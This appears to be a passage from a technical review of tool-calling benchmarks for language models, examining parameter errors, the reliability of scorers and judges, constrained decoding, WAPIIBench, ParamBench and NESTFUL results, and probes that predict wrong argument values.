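| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 23.0% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.8% | 24.3% | 20.9% | 27.6% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 25.8% | 33.2% |

GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of parameter errors, but only because it so often failed to call the right tools. When it did call them, it got arguments wrong more often than every other model except Qwen3-235B.

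*PluginEval* divides parameter errors further, into errors about time (8% to 10% of requests that need a tool), missing arguments (4% to 6%) and other incorrect values (4% to 5%). Time errors were the largest group for every model, although the strict rule for dates may be part of the reason. The dentist call, with its wrong hour and missing clinic, would count only once although it fits two groups. *PluginEval* has no separate group for added arguments such as `notify` and `priority`.

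A model's overall score depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard items. The best model was right on 94% of easy requests, 65% of medium ones and 11% of hard ones. On a set with more easy items, its overall score rose from 68% to 82%. The change in mix alone would have raised it to only about 77%, so the easier set probably differs in other ways too.

Three people checked 300 of the judge's verdicts. They confirmed every verdict of a missed tool or needless call in the sample, 95% to 99% of the "correct" verdicts, and 88% to 93% of the parameter errors. Deciding whether arguments match is evidently the hardest part of judging. For Claude Opus 4.6, these rates would mean the judge wrongly marked about 1 to 2% of requests as parameter errors and wrongly passed about 1 to 3%, so the mistakes could roughly cancel out in the model's overall score.

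### People re-judging benchmark verdicts

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) compared official verdicts with human ones on BFCL, the retail part of τ²-Bench (which simulates customer service), and two benchmarks that give agents large collections of tools through the Model Context Protocol. Three experts read the record of each run, including the tool calls, results and changes to the environment, and decided whether the agent had achieved the user's goal. Adjudication settled any disagreements.

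| Benchmark | Scoring method | Tasks reviewed | Verdicts people disagreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | final database and checks on the reply | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | language-model judge | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL V4 | call matching and final state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | language-model judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
| All | | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

The human verdicts also contain some error. The review took 89 hours of annotators' time, or about 11 minutes per task. If all three experts read every task, each spent less than four minutes per task on average.

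Some causes of disagreement concern arguments. BFCL's scorer sometimes failed a run over a difference in punctuation, so an agent could fail for leaving one comma out of an otherwise acceptable message. The scorer also sometimes compared an entire stored object when the request concerned only some of its fields. Other BFCL errors concerned the whole task, such as counting unimportant differences in the final state as failures, or ending a test before the agent could correct a mistake.

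In τ²-Bench, 8 of the 11 disputed verdicts were failures that people considered successes. In one, the user cancelled two flight reservations and asked for the cost of the others. The agent made all five expected calls and correctly answered $708, but the scorer required the text "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. The other three were passes that should have been failures. One agent transferred a customer to a human instead of processing two returns, and it passed because the expected database was also unchanged.

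LiveMCPBench's judge wrote new grading criteria for each task on every run, so the same behaviour could pass under one set and fail under another. Judges on these benchmarks also credited work that the agent had not done, or looked only at the final answer.

Vaghasiya and colleagues do not break down the disagreements by cause, so the share that concerns arguments is unknown. The tasks reviewed for BFCL include multi-turn conversations scored by final state, so the 20% is not an error rate for argument matching. On BFCL's single-turn items, replacing the official checker with Switchcraft's more tolerant one changed accuracy by less than 3 points.

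### How selecting cases affects the error rate

Vaghasiya and colleagues write that annotators inspected "each flagged instance", but they give no rule for flagging. If they flagged tasks that looked suspicious, the error rate among those tasks would be higher than in the whole benchmark. For example, if a scorer is wrong on 50 of 1,000 tasks and reviewers flag 200 tasks that include 40 of those errors, they would find an error rate of 20%, although the true rate is 5%.

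Flagging only failures would distort the audit in a different way, because it would find good answers that the scorer rejected but never bad answers that it passed. The scorer would then look too strict even if both kinds of error were equally common.

This is unlikely to have affected LiveMCPBench, since the 95 reviewed tasks match the full set that the researchers ran. The BFCL result is better read as 40 confirmed errors than as an estimate that a fifth of all its verdicts are wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues also had some incentive to find errors, because their paper introduces their own benchmark, for which they report 95.5% agreement with people.

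An evaluator can avoid the problem by sampling verdicts at random, or by sampling each type of verdict separately and weighting the results by how common each type is. *PluginEval* sampled each type separately when it audited its judge but did not weight its overall agreement of 94% to 97%, so the category figures are more informative.

### Whether rankings survive scoring errors

Scoring errors that affect all models equally do not change the models' expected order. Suppose a scorer rejects 10% of good answers and accepts 5% of bad ones. A model that is right 80% of the time would score 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 73%, and one that is right 76% of the time would score 69.6%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.4, which makes it harder to detect.

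*BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking tasks, found its rankings fairly stable under simulated errors of this kind. In 500 simulations that added errors at its own scorer's error rates, the top two models never changed places, and six of the nine models always kept their exact rank. But the simulations used the same error rates for every model and treated errors as independent. Rankings are more likely to change when a scorer is harsher on one model's style than on another's.

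Correcting scoring errors has changed rankings. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined a comparison on airline tasks in which a general-purpose agent program trailed a specialized one by 13 points. The general-purpose program often ended conversations in a way that did not trigger scoring, so only 51% of its runs were actually scored and the rest counted as failures. Scoring the remaining runs by the same rule produced a tie.

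Smaller corrections changed the results less. On the banking part of τ²-Bench, Liu found that an announced update to the scorer reversed 4 of 136 pairwise orderings of models and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Updated criteria for the airline part changed 77 of 800 verdicts and moved models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points. The tasks also keep changing. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the next version of the benchmark substantively changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks.

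Two other studies found larger changes. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) corrected a faulty scorer, and the overall pass rate dropped from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24.0 and 33.6 points, enough to change some comparisons between them. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected the reference answers in a test of writing database queries, and 16 systems moved by an average of five places in the ranking.

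Models with similar scores are the most likely to swap ranks. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong et al., 2026) found that the top ten agents on each of three leaderboards fell into at most two statistically distinct groups. On one coding benchmark, neighbouring agents were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, while the share of passes overturned by stricter tests varied by about 2 points between agents.

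In the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, 23 runs of the same agent on LiveMCPBench scored between 57.9% and 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Both the agent's behaviour and the judge's criteria varied between runs. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 15 points about one time in twenty. The audit used only one agent per benchmark, so it cannot show whether the errors it found would change how models rank.

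*PluginEval* has far more items, so its scores should vary less. GPT-5.4 scores 18 points below Claude Opus 4.6, and the judge's measured error rates are too low to explain that gap. But the 2.6-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could disappear if the judge were slightly more lenient towards one of them, and the audit of the judge does not report error rates by model.

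## Measured rates of illegal and unnecessary arguments

WAPIIBench counts illegal and unnecessary arguments separately, so it can show whether a model invents parameters or adds real ones that the task doesn't need. Its first results, from 2025, are for models that were given no documentation for the web services. The 2026 sequel tests two remedies: giving the model documentation and blocking illegal arguments during generation.

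### The tasks

WAPIIBench has 395 tasks, one for each operation in the published specifications of four web services: Slack (174 tasks), Asana (167), Google Calendar (37) and Google Sheets (17). One task is to create a secondary calendar named "Example Calendar" in the Los Angeles time zone. The reference request has two arguments, `summary` for the name and `timeZone`. The model sees the task as a comment in a JavaScript file and completes the code below it. The evaluation program captures the resulting request and compares it with the reference.

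Each model does every task in two versions. In the first, the code stops just before the operation, which the model has to choose. In the second, the code already contains the correct operation and the model writes only the arguments, much as in a tool call with the tool already chosen. The rates of illegal and unnecessary arguments below come from the second version.

Maninger and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write the tasks and reference requests from the full specifications. Automatic checks found 9 items that did not fit the specifications. The researchers then read all 395 items, found problems in 58 and corrected them.

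The task design probably keeps the rate of unnecessary arguments low. The researchers instructed Gemini to state every expected value in the task, and instructed the tested models to leave out parameters they don't need. An ordinary user's request leaves more for a model to guess. The researchers also note that Gemini used optional parameters sparingly and often wrote placeholder values instead of realistic ones.

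The rate of illegal arguments depends on the specifications, which can be wrong. The researchers fixed several errors in them, and Slack's specification was missing some later changes to the service. If an error remains, a model can be marked wrong for an argument that the real service would accept.

### Rates when models work from memory

The 2025 tests covered 21 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, most of them trained specifically on code, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. None of the models was given the specifications. Slack's alone is about 126,000 tokens long, which exceeds the context window of most of the models. The results therefore measure these older models' knowledge of four services from training. They are a poor guide to how current leading models perform when given a schema, since those models rarely violate it.

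When open models were given the correct operation, 6% to 31% of the arguments they wrote were illegal, and 3% to 8% were unnecessary. Every model wrote more illegal arguments than unnecessary ones.

| Model | Illegal | Unnecessary | Missing | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 31% | 3% | 51% | 8% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 14% | 7% | 35% | 25% |
| Code Llama 70B | 9% | 5% | 21% | 40% |
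| Code Llama 7B | 6% | 5% | 52% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 1% | 7% | 77% |

The first two rates are shares of the arguments the model wrote, and the third is a share of the reference arguments. All three cover only programs that ran, while the last column covers all tasks.

Code Llama 7B had the lowest rate of illegal arguments of any open model, but it also left out about half of the arguments it should have written, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows the service well. Between 11% and 65% of the open models' working programs contained at least one illegal argument.

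The rates also varied by service. On Slack, 20% of StarCoder2 15B's arguments were illegal, compared with 2% on Google Calendar. On both services, 10% were unnecessary. Maninger and colleagues suggest that such differences reflect how often each service appears in the training data. The model may have learned which parameters Google Calendar accepts but not when to use them, although 37 tasks are too few to be sure.

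When the model also had to choose the operation, precision (51% to 75%) was higher than recall (33% to 69%) for every open model that produced working code, so these models left out needed arguments more often than they added unwanted ones. Several models, including all the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder ones, produced almost no working code in this version, so they have no meaningful scores.

### What documentation changes

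The sequel covers 24 open models, most of which were also in the first study, and the same two GPT models. Its first remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt.

Maninger and colleagues split each specification into entries, one per operation, so that each parameter's description stays with its operation. They convert each entry and the task description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They then retrieve the five entries closest to the task and put them in the prompt in a compact format, cut off at 8,000 characters for most models. The right entry ranked first for 75.7% of tasks and was in the top five for 95.2%.

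When models were given the operation, documentation reduced the number of programs with illegal arguments by 60% on average. But the average share of fully correct programs hardly changed, mainly because most models also added more unnecessary arguments.

StarCoder2 15B shows the trade-off clearly. With documentation, the share of its arguments that were illegal fell from 14% to 4%, but the share that were unnecessary rose from 6% to 19%, so unexpected arguments rose overall from 20% to 23%. The model left out fewer needed arguments (20%, down from 36%), which is probably why its share of fully correct programs still rose slightly, from 24% to 28%. Unnecessary arguments increased less in larger commercial models, from 1% to 6% for GPT-4o and from 1% to 9% for GPT-4o mini.

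Models often added `opt_pretty`, an Asana debugging option that appears in every Asana entry the program retrieves. The researchers suggest that models use the retrieved text as guidance and include as many of the listed parameters as possible, especially those that appear repeatedly.

The experiment may exaggerate this effect. Even when the prompt already contained the correct operation, the program retrieved five entries, so at least four described other operations. A parameter from one of these could be illegal in the model's request, which may also explain some of the remaining illegal arguments. Supplying only the correct operation's entry would test more fairly whether documentation itself encourages unnecessary arguments.

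For ordinary tool calling, the results with documentation are more relevant than those from memory, because the model always receives the tool's schema. In the dentist example, a model that had never seen `create_event` would be unlikely to produce its `notify` parameter, but a model given the schema may fill it in.

Documentation helped much more when the models had to find the operation themselves. It raised the average share of correct programs from 13% to 22%, excluding models that produced no working code. The effect varied widely between models. StarCoder 1B rose from 3% to 22%, while Code Llama 13B fell from 18% to 4%.

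Maninger and colleagues repeated the tests on 28 tasks adapted from public code on GitHub, covering 11 services. When the operation was supplied, documentation cut the number of programs with illegal arguments by about half and again left average correctness almost unchanged. The set is too small to compare individual models, since each task accounts for 3.6 percentage points.

### How constrained decoding works

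The second remedy is constrained decoding, which prevents the model from writing anything that would break the schema. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding adds a check at each step:

1. The model assigns its probabilities as usual.
2. A separate program tests whether the text so far, followed by a given token, could still become a valid request.
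3. It sets the probability of every token that fails the test to zero.
4. The model continues with the most likely token that remains.

To build the test, Maninger and colleagues translate each service's specification into regular expressions, which are patterns that a piece of text either matches or doesn't. The patterns limit what the model can write at each step. After the request method, they allow only addresses that support that method. After the address, they allow only that operation's parameters, each in its proper place in the request. After a parameter's name, they allow only values of the right type. The patterns also prevent the model from repeating an argument in the same place or closing the list before it has written every required argument.

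In the dentist example, suppose the model has finished `duration_minutes` and written a comma and an opening quotation mark. It would next write `priority`, but the check blocks this because no parameter of `create_event` begins that way. Since the model has already opened a new argument name, it has to write one of the remaining permitted names. Blocking the illegal argument therefore supplies a missing argument if the model writes `location`, but adds an unnecessary one if it writes `time_zone`.

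### Results of constrained decoding

When models were given the operation, blocking illegal arguments mostly led them to write correct ones. The averages below cover the open models. The averages for illegal and unnecessary arguments are calculated from each model's published figures.

| Average for open models | From memory | With documentation | With constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal arguments | 17% | 7% | 0% |
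| Unnecessary arguments | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| Programs that ran | 98% | 93% | 85% |
| Fully correct programs | 26% | about 26% | 57% |

The zero follows from the method's design, since the model cannot write a name that the patterns exclude. The rise in correct programs is more informative. Unnecessary arguments increased by only about two points, so few of the blocked arguments can have become unnecessary ones. Missing arguments fell from about 36% to 3% in programs that ran. Apparently, the models had often been including the right information but under the wrong name or in the wrong position.

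The benchmark probably makes constrained decoding look somewhat more effective than it would be in everyday use. The patterns force the model to include required arguments, and the reference requests contain few optional ones. The patterns would not make a model add the dentist's address, for example, because `location` is optional.

Maninger and colleagues report a 143% improvement in correctness. This figure is the average of each model's relative gain, so models that started with very low scores have a large influence on it. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 10% to 60%, a gain of 500%. The average score rose from 26% to 57%, an increase of about 120%.

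When models also had to choose the operation, constrained decoding eliminated operations that don't exist, but it could not determine which real one was right. On average, only 28% of programs were fully correct. On the tasks from GitHub, correctness rose by 18% when the operation was supplied and by 69% when it was not. Every model improved on the original tasks, but a few did worse on the GitHub tasks.

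Adding documentation to constrained decoding raised average correctness by 43% when the model had to choose the operation, but lowered it by 14% when the operation was supplied. In the second case, constrained decoding already prevented illegal arguments, and the documentation still encouraged unnecessary ones.

### Costs and limits of constrained decoding

The most direct drawback of constraints is slower generation. On one graphics processor, StarCoder2 wrote about 30 tokens per second without constraints and 7 to 10 with them. The researchers wrote their own checking program for flexibility and did little to make it fast. They cite other systems that do much of the checking in advance and add almost no delay.

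More programs also failed to run. With the operation supplied, the share that ran fell from 98% to 85%. Some programs were incomplete or crashed, and in other cases the search for a permitted token took too long or found none. CodeT5+ 6B found no permitted token in 43 of the 395 tasks. Maninger and colleagues suspect that removing tokens pushes models away from how they would normally write. For instance, the researchers' patterns allow only the most common way of laying out a request, and some models may normally use another.

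The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities as the model generates text, so the researchers could not apply it to GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. A developer who uses a commercial model has to rely on whatever its provider offers, such as OpenAI's strict mode.

Guaranteeing correct names and types doesn't prevent most value errors. The patterns don't enforce numeric ranges or text formats, even where the specification states them. They also don't enforce rules that appear only in prose. For example, Google Calendar's `maxResults` parameter can't exceed 250, but that limit appears only in the parameter's description, so a value of 1,000 would pass. The 15:00 start in the dentist call and `notify` would also pass.

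Constrained decoding may also hide a problem that an illegal argument would have revealed. If a user asks for a high-priority appointment and the calendar has no such setting, a validator that rejects `priority` gives the model a reason to tell the user. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing the argument, so the user may never learn that the request was only partly fulfilled.

Maninger and colleagues recommend constrained decoding unconditionally for this kind of task. The evidence supports this recommendation for the open models they tested, at least where a program can discard broken output and try again. The evidence is less clear for models that have already learned the schema, because they produce fewer illegal arguments and constrained decoding would still have its drawbacks.

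### GPT-4o's lower score in the sequel

GPT-4o's results differ between the two papers, although both use the same 395 tasks. When given the operation but no documentation, it was fully correct on 77% of tasks in the first paper and 59% in the second.

| GPT-4o, from memory | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct, operation supplied | 77% | 59% |
| Illegal arguments, operation supplied | 5% | 15% |
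| Missing arguments, operation supplied | 7% | 23% |
| Correct values under correct names, operation supplied | 95% | 96% |
| Fully correct, model chooses operation | 60% | 58% |

The sequel does not discuss this drop. It describes the new results as consistent with the earlier ones and attributes "small" differences to minor changes in the prompt and evaluation program. An 18-point drop is not small, and other models' results also changed. Code Llama 7B fell from 23% to 5% with the operation supplied, while Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B rose from 3% to 24%. GPT-4o mini stayed at 63%.

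Some changes to the prompt are visible in the published versions. The new prompt tells models to prefer a particular authentication method and always use a secure connection. It also removes the slot for extra instructions that came just before the code. The first two changes are unlikely to explain most of the drop, because they apply to both versions of the test and GPT-4o's score barely changed in the version where it had to choose the operation.

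The cause is probably something specific to the version that supplies the operation. In the follow-up, GPT-4o did about as well when it had to find the operation itself as when it was given the correct one, which makes little sense if the scores reflect its knowledge. Adding the relevant documentation to the prompt didn't fix the problem. When the operation was supplied, 14% of GPT-4o's arguments were still illegal, and it left out about a quarter of the arguments it needed. With the same documentation, it left out only 5% when it chose the operation itself.

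Misplaced arguments count as both illegal and missing, so they could explain why both rates rose while the accuracy of values stayed the same. GPT-4o might have begun its answer in a way that didn't fit the unfinished line of code, for example by repeating part of it. The researchers also rewrote the step that extracts the request from the generated code, which could have changed how they scored such answers. Neither paper gives enough detail to confirm this, but the researchers have published the generated code from both studies, so someone could check by running both sets through the same scorer.

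The discrepancy affects one of the second paper's main comparisons. Maninger and colleagues point out that Code Llama 70B with constrained decoding beat GPT-4o, 72% to 59%, but GPT-4o's 77% in the first paper would have put it ahead. The changes between the papers tripled GPT-4o's measured rate of illegal arguments, so a difference of several points between models tested under different setups may mean very little.

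### Renamed arguments and "hallucination escape"

A model can also write an illegal argument out of habit, even when it is given the schema. To test this, Qi and colleagues took about 1,000 requests from BFCL V3 and another collection, Seal-Tools, and prepared six versions of the tools for each request. One version kept the original tool. The other five replaced it with an equivalent tool under a different name, rewrote its description, renamed its arguments, combined these three changes, or added similar tools as distractions. A correct call remained possible in every version.

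In the dentist example, one version of the calendar tool might use `begins_at` instead of `start`. If a model still wrote `start`, its call would have one illegal argument and one missing argument.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B. In the two versions with renamed arguments, 24% to 28% of calls to the correct tool had an argument error, meaning an undefined argument name or a value that was wrong or broke the schema.

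The undefined names seem to come partly from the arguments that models associate with a tool's name. The researchers gave six models a tool's name without its schema and had each model write the call ten times. They compared the argument names in each attempt with that model's most frequent set. The average Jaccard index was between 0.57 and 0.71, so the models were fairly consistent in which arguments they gave the tool.

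When the real schema contradicted those expectations, stronger expectations correlated with more errors, at 0.50 to 0.64 for undefined argument names and 0.30 to 0.38 for bad values. This difference is plausible because an expected name can directly replace the real one, while a value usually depends on the request.

Qi and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to detect such conflicts from the model's internal activity. They sorted the conflicting cases by the classifier's score and compared the lowest fifth with the highest.

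| Undefined argument names | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 7.2% | 33.8% |

The paper mainly examines what happens when developers try to reduce these errors. The researchers applied five existing methods, which either train the model further or adjust its internal activity, using only the original tools. The rate of choosing the wrong tool fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points on those tools, but error rates mostly rose on the other versions of the tools. The paper calls this "hallucination escape".

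The paper reports an increase of 13.5 points across the other five versions, but its detailed results show that this is the sum of the five changes. The average increase is about 2.7 points per version. Over all six versions, each method left the error rate 0.2 to 2.0 points higher than before, so the methods did not help overall but did little harm.

In the "hallucination escape" experiment, errors moved from one set of tools to another. The experiment doesn't show that suppressing one type of error produces another, though the name could suggest it. None of the methods changed the rate of argument errors by more than 1.5 points in any version. WAPIIBench provides better evidence of a trade-off between error types, since documentation reduced illegal arguments but increased unnecessary ones. The results for constrained decoding show that such a trade-off can be small.

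EscapeGuard, the method introduced in the study, uses the classifier to detect a likely conflict and then increases the model's attention to the tool's actual schema. It reduced undefined argument names by up to 67%. Like documentation, it makes the permitted parameters more prominent, so it could also lead models to use more of them. The study counts undefined names and bad values, but does not count unnecessary arguments separately.

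## Values that fit the schema but are wrong

Constrained decoding can make a call follow its schema, but leading models rarely break the schema anyway. Yu and colleagues audited the failed calls of seven such models and found that only 2.1% violated their schema. The rest followed it but had wrong values, like the 15:00 start in the dentist call.

The audit was preliminary, and the paper doesn't name the seven models or the tasks. The figure also can't hold for every test in the paper. Without examples, GPT-5.4 scored 5.7% on BFCL because it rarely wrote a call the scorer could parse. Still, the finding is consistent with *ComplexFuncBench*, a set of 1,000 travel-booking tasks from January 2025, where wrong values made up 78.8% of Qwen2.5-72B's errors.

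### Three sources of difficulty

Yu and colleagues trace wrong values to deep nesting, parameters that depend on one another, and values that come from an earlier tool's output. Their examples are from cloud networking.

`ListTransitRouterRouteEntries`, a tool that lists network routes, has a nested parameter, `Filters`, which takes a list of filter objects, each with a `Value` field that is also a list. The model has to put every value at the right depth and in the right filter. If the calendar tool took a list of reminders, each with its own list of recipients, a call that sent Ana's reminder to Ben would still fit the schema.

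Some parameters are required only when another parameter has certain values. `NextHopId`, which identifies the next stop for network traffic, is required when `NextHopType` is "RouterInterface". Another tool requires a `peerInfo` object only when `type` is "VBR". Public schemas usually describe such rules in prose, so a call can omit a required argument and still pass validation.

To list the switches in a network with `DescribeVSwitches`, a model needs the `VpcId` that `DescribeVpcs` returned earlier. That output may have dozens of fields in several layers, and a wrong identifier can have the same type as the right one. In a similar case from *ComplexFuncBench*, a user wants a hotel with a pool and free wifi. The search tool takes "facility::433, facility::107", and the model must call another tool first to get those codes.

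### How ParamBench grades difficulty

Yu and colleagues built the benchmark ParamBench around these difficulties. It has 1,022 instances and uses 81 cloud-networking tools. Each instance names the tool, so the model only has to fill in its arguments. A program measures how deeply the required parameters are nested, how many fields depend on another field, how many values come from earlier outputs, and how deeply those values are nested in the outputs. It then assigns each instance the first level in the table whose conditions the instance meets.

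| Level | Nesting depth | Dependent fields | Values from earlier outputs | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | none | none | 10% |
| L2 | at most 1 | none | at most one, at the top level | 19% |
| L3 | at most 2 | none | any | 20% |
| L4 | at most 3 | at least one | any | 25% |
| L5 | anything else | anything else | anything else | 25% |

A fixed rule avoids disagreements between human graders, but this one doesn't always rank difficulty sensibly. For example, a call with parameters nested three deep is rated L5, but only L4 if one field depends on another.

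In the paper's sample L5 instance, the task is to retrieve a database's performance curves between 03:00 and 09:00 Beijing time "today". The model has to take the database's identifier from one earlier output, work out the date from another, convert the times to UTC, and translate the requested curves into three metric names. The correct start is 19:00 UTC on the previous day. If the model wrote 03:00 UTC instead, the call would fit the schema but request the wrong six hours.

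However, this instance doesn't seem to fit the published rule. L5 requires parameters nested at least three deep, but the four values in the reference call are all plain text. The scoring would also count listing the three metric names in another order as an error, even if the service returned the same curves, because the names form a single text value.

Some ParamBench instances come from the records of an industrial network-diagnosis system, with steps that people had verified. Yu and colleagues generated the hard instances from the tools' schemas. They kept a generated instance if it had all the required fields, its reference call passed schema validation, and its difficulty level matched its nesting. These checks would not catch a reference value that fits the schema but is wrong, and the paper describes no human review of the generated values.

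### Calls that are mostly right

Yu and colleagues report both exact match and F1 on flattened path-value pairs. Hammer2.1-7B, a small open model trained for tool calling, scored 33.1% on ParamBench by exact match and 78.3% by F1. If the F1 is an average over calls, the fully correct calls scored 100% each, so the failed calls averaged (78.3 − 33.1) / 66.9, or about 68%. A typical failed call was therefore mostly right, with perhaps one or two wrong fields.

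The paper also tests models on six other benchmarks. One of them, *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024), contains more than 1,800 tasks in which later calls use the results of earlier ones. Yu and colleagues split these chains of calls into single calls, again with the tool already chosen. The table gives results for models given three examples in the prompt.

| Model | ParamBench, exact match | ParamBench, F1 | NESTFUL, exact match | NESTFUL, F1 |
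|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.5% | 78.5% | 42.0% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 80.9% | 32.0% | 42.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.9% | 78.9% | 36.6% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 39.2% | 65.7% | 31.0% | 42.8% |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 33.1% | 78.3% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Without examples, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 29.4% on ParamBench and 33.4% on NESTFUL, the highest NESTFUL score of the four large models in that setting.

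Exact match and F1 are much closer on NESTFUL. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.7's failed calls had an average F1 of only about 16%. Many NESTFUL tools take only one or two arguments, so a call with one wrong value can earn little partial credit.

Hammer2.1-7B came within 1.4 points of the far larger Claude Opus 4.7 on ParamBench. The test set has 293 instances, so the difference is four calls. Either the small model is unusually good at this task, or much of what the task requires has little to do with general ability.

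### How much of a low score comes from the test

Scores on *ComplexFuncBench* can depend heavily on the scoring method and the input. The benchmark's own scorer accepts a call if it is identical to the reference, if it returns the same result from the service, or if GPT-4o judges it equivalent. By that standard, GPT-4o got 80.6% of its calls right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 79.3%. When Yu and colleagues adapted the benchmark and scored it by exact match, the four newer models in the table got 42.5% to 46.5%.

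The newer models are unlikely to be that much worse at the task. Exact match rejects "NY" for "New York", but the original scorer accepts it. Yu and colleagues also cut every earlier output to 280 characters, although the benchmark was designed to test long outputs. In the car-rental task from *Judges Follow the Reference*, the vehicle's identifier came much later in the search result, so a model that saw only 280 characters could not have copied it. Four of the five small models that the researchers trained on the adapted data also reached 43% to 45%, which would make sense if the input often lacked the answer.

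Missing conventions probably explain some of the NESTFUL errors. One NESTFUL task asks for the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster with sides of 3.4 feet. The reference makes four calls:

1. Calculate the area of the square.
2. Divide it by 2.
3. Divide the result by pi.
4. Take the square root, which gives 1.3564.

Each call has a label, and later calls refer to earlier results by label instead of repeating the number. A model that wrote the correct number where the reference has a label would fail under exact match. Without examples, Yu and colleagues' prompt does little to help the model choose between a label and a number. Three examples raised Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8.6 points, probably in part by showing it the convention.

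In the original version of NESTFUL, the model plans the whole chain, so it can reach the right answer with calls that don't match the reference. For example, dividing the poster's area by pi before dividing it by 2 gives the same radius but counts as a mismatch. Basu and colleagues therefore also report how often a model's calls all run and produce the right answer. With three examples, GPT-4o matched the full reference on 28% of tasks and got the right answer on 60%, so it solved at least 32% of the tasks with calls that differed from the reference.

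Newer results on the original benchmark appear in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026).

| Model | Reported by | Full match with the reference | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basu and colleagues | 28% | 60% |
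| GPT-5.4 | Jin and colleagues | 42% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Jin and colleagues | 41% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Jin and colleagues | 40% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | Popescu and colleagues | 25% | 35% |

The results in the middle three rows need confirmation. Jin and colleagues ran those models as baselines for their own system. Going from one example to three raised all five scores of all three models by exactly 0.02, which would rarely happen with independent measurements.

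Qwen3-8B's scores for names also hide wrong values. The model's F1 was 0.98 for tool names and 0.77 for argument names, but it matched only a quarter of the full references. Some of that drop comes from requiring a whole chain to be right.

These comparisons don't give a single estimate of how many failures are due to the test rather than the model. The share is clearly large for NESTFUL and ComplexFuncBench, but it is unknown for ParamBench because nobody has published ParamBench results with a more tolerant scorer or an audit of its reference values.

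### Nested values and longer chains

*NesTools* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a separate score for nested arguments, which take their values from earlier calls. GPT-4o had an F1 of 77.0% over all arguments and 71.3% over nested ones. The gap was much wider for Qwen2-7B, at 42.1% and 19.1%. Llama 3.1 405B did better on nested arguments, with 75.7% against 67.4% overall, and the researchers found that Llama models often gave ordinary values the wrong type.

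Nested values must come from the output of an earlier call. Qwen2-7B's most common mistake with them was not using an earlier output at all, while Llama 3.1 8B more often used an earlier output, but the wrong one. The tools in NesTools don't run, so models write a placeholder for each earlier result. The benchmark tests whether a model can identify where a value comes from, but not whether it can find the value in a long response. The published results cover only models from 2024 or earlier.

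Newer tests vary the length of the chain of calls, and their results disagree. *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DepthBench, which accepts any sequence of calls that leads to the right answer. With three examples, GPT-5 solved 88% to 97% of tasks that needed one to five chained calls, but only 60% of those that needed six. The six-step tasks also combine branching patterns that the shorter ones lack, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

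GPT-5 did much worse in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025), where its success rate fell from 72.5% with five necessary functions to 15.0% with twenty. If each step had failed independently and at the same rate, the success rate with twenty would have been about 28%. The tasks included up to 40 irrelevant functions, and even the best models often made unnecessary calls.

In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 scored between 73% and 96% on chains of 2 to 20 calls. A task counted as correct only if the model made every required call with the right arguments. With only 52 tasks, each score has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 12 points, which is far too small to explain the difference from GPT-5's 15%. The difficulty of finding a route probably matters more than the number of calls in it.

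### Predicting a wrong value before the model writes it

If most bad calls pass the schema check, a developer needs another way to spot them. Yu and colleagues use the model's hidden state just before the model writes a value to predict whether that value will be correct. The hidden state is the long list of numbers that each layer uses to represent the text so far.

Their predictor is a linear probe, which calculates r = σ(w · h + b), where h is the hidden state, w is the learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. To train the probe, the researchers had the model generate values for tasks with known answers and labelled each value by whether it matched the known answer. They trained separate probes on different layers, and the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network.

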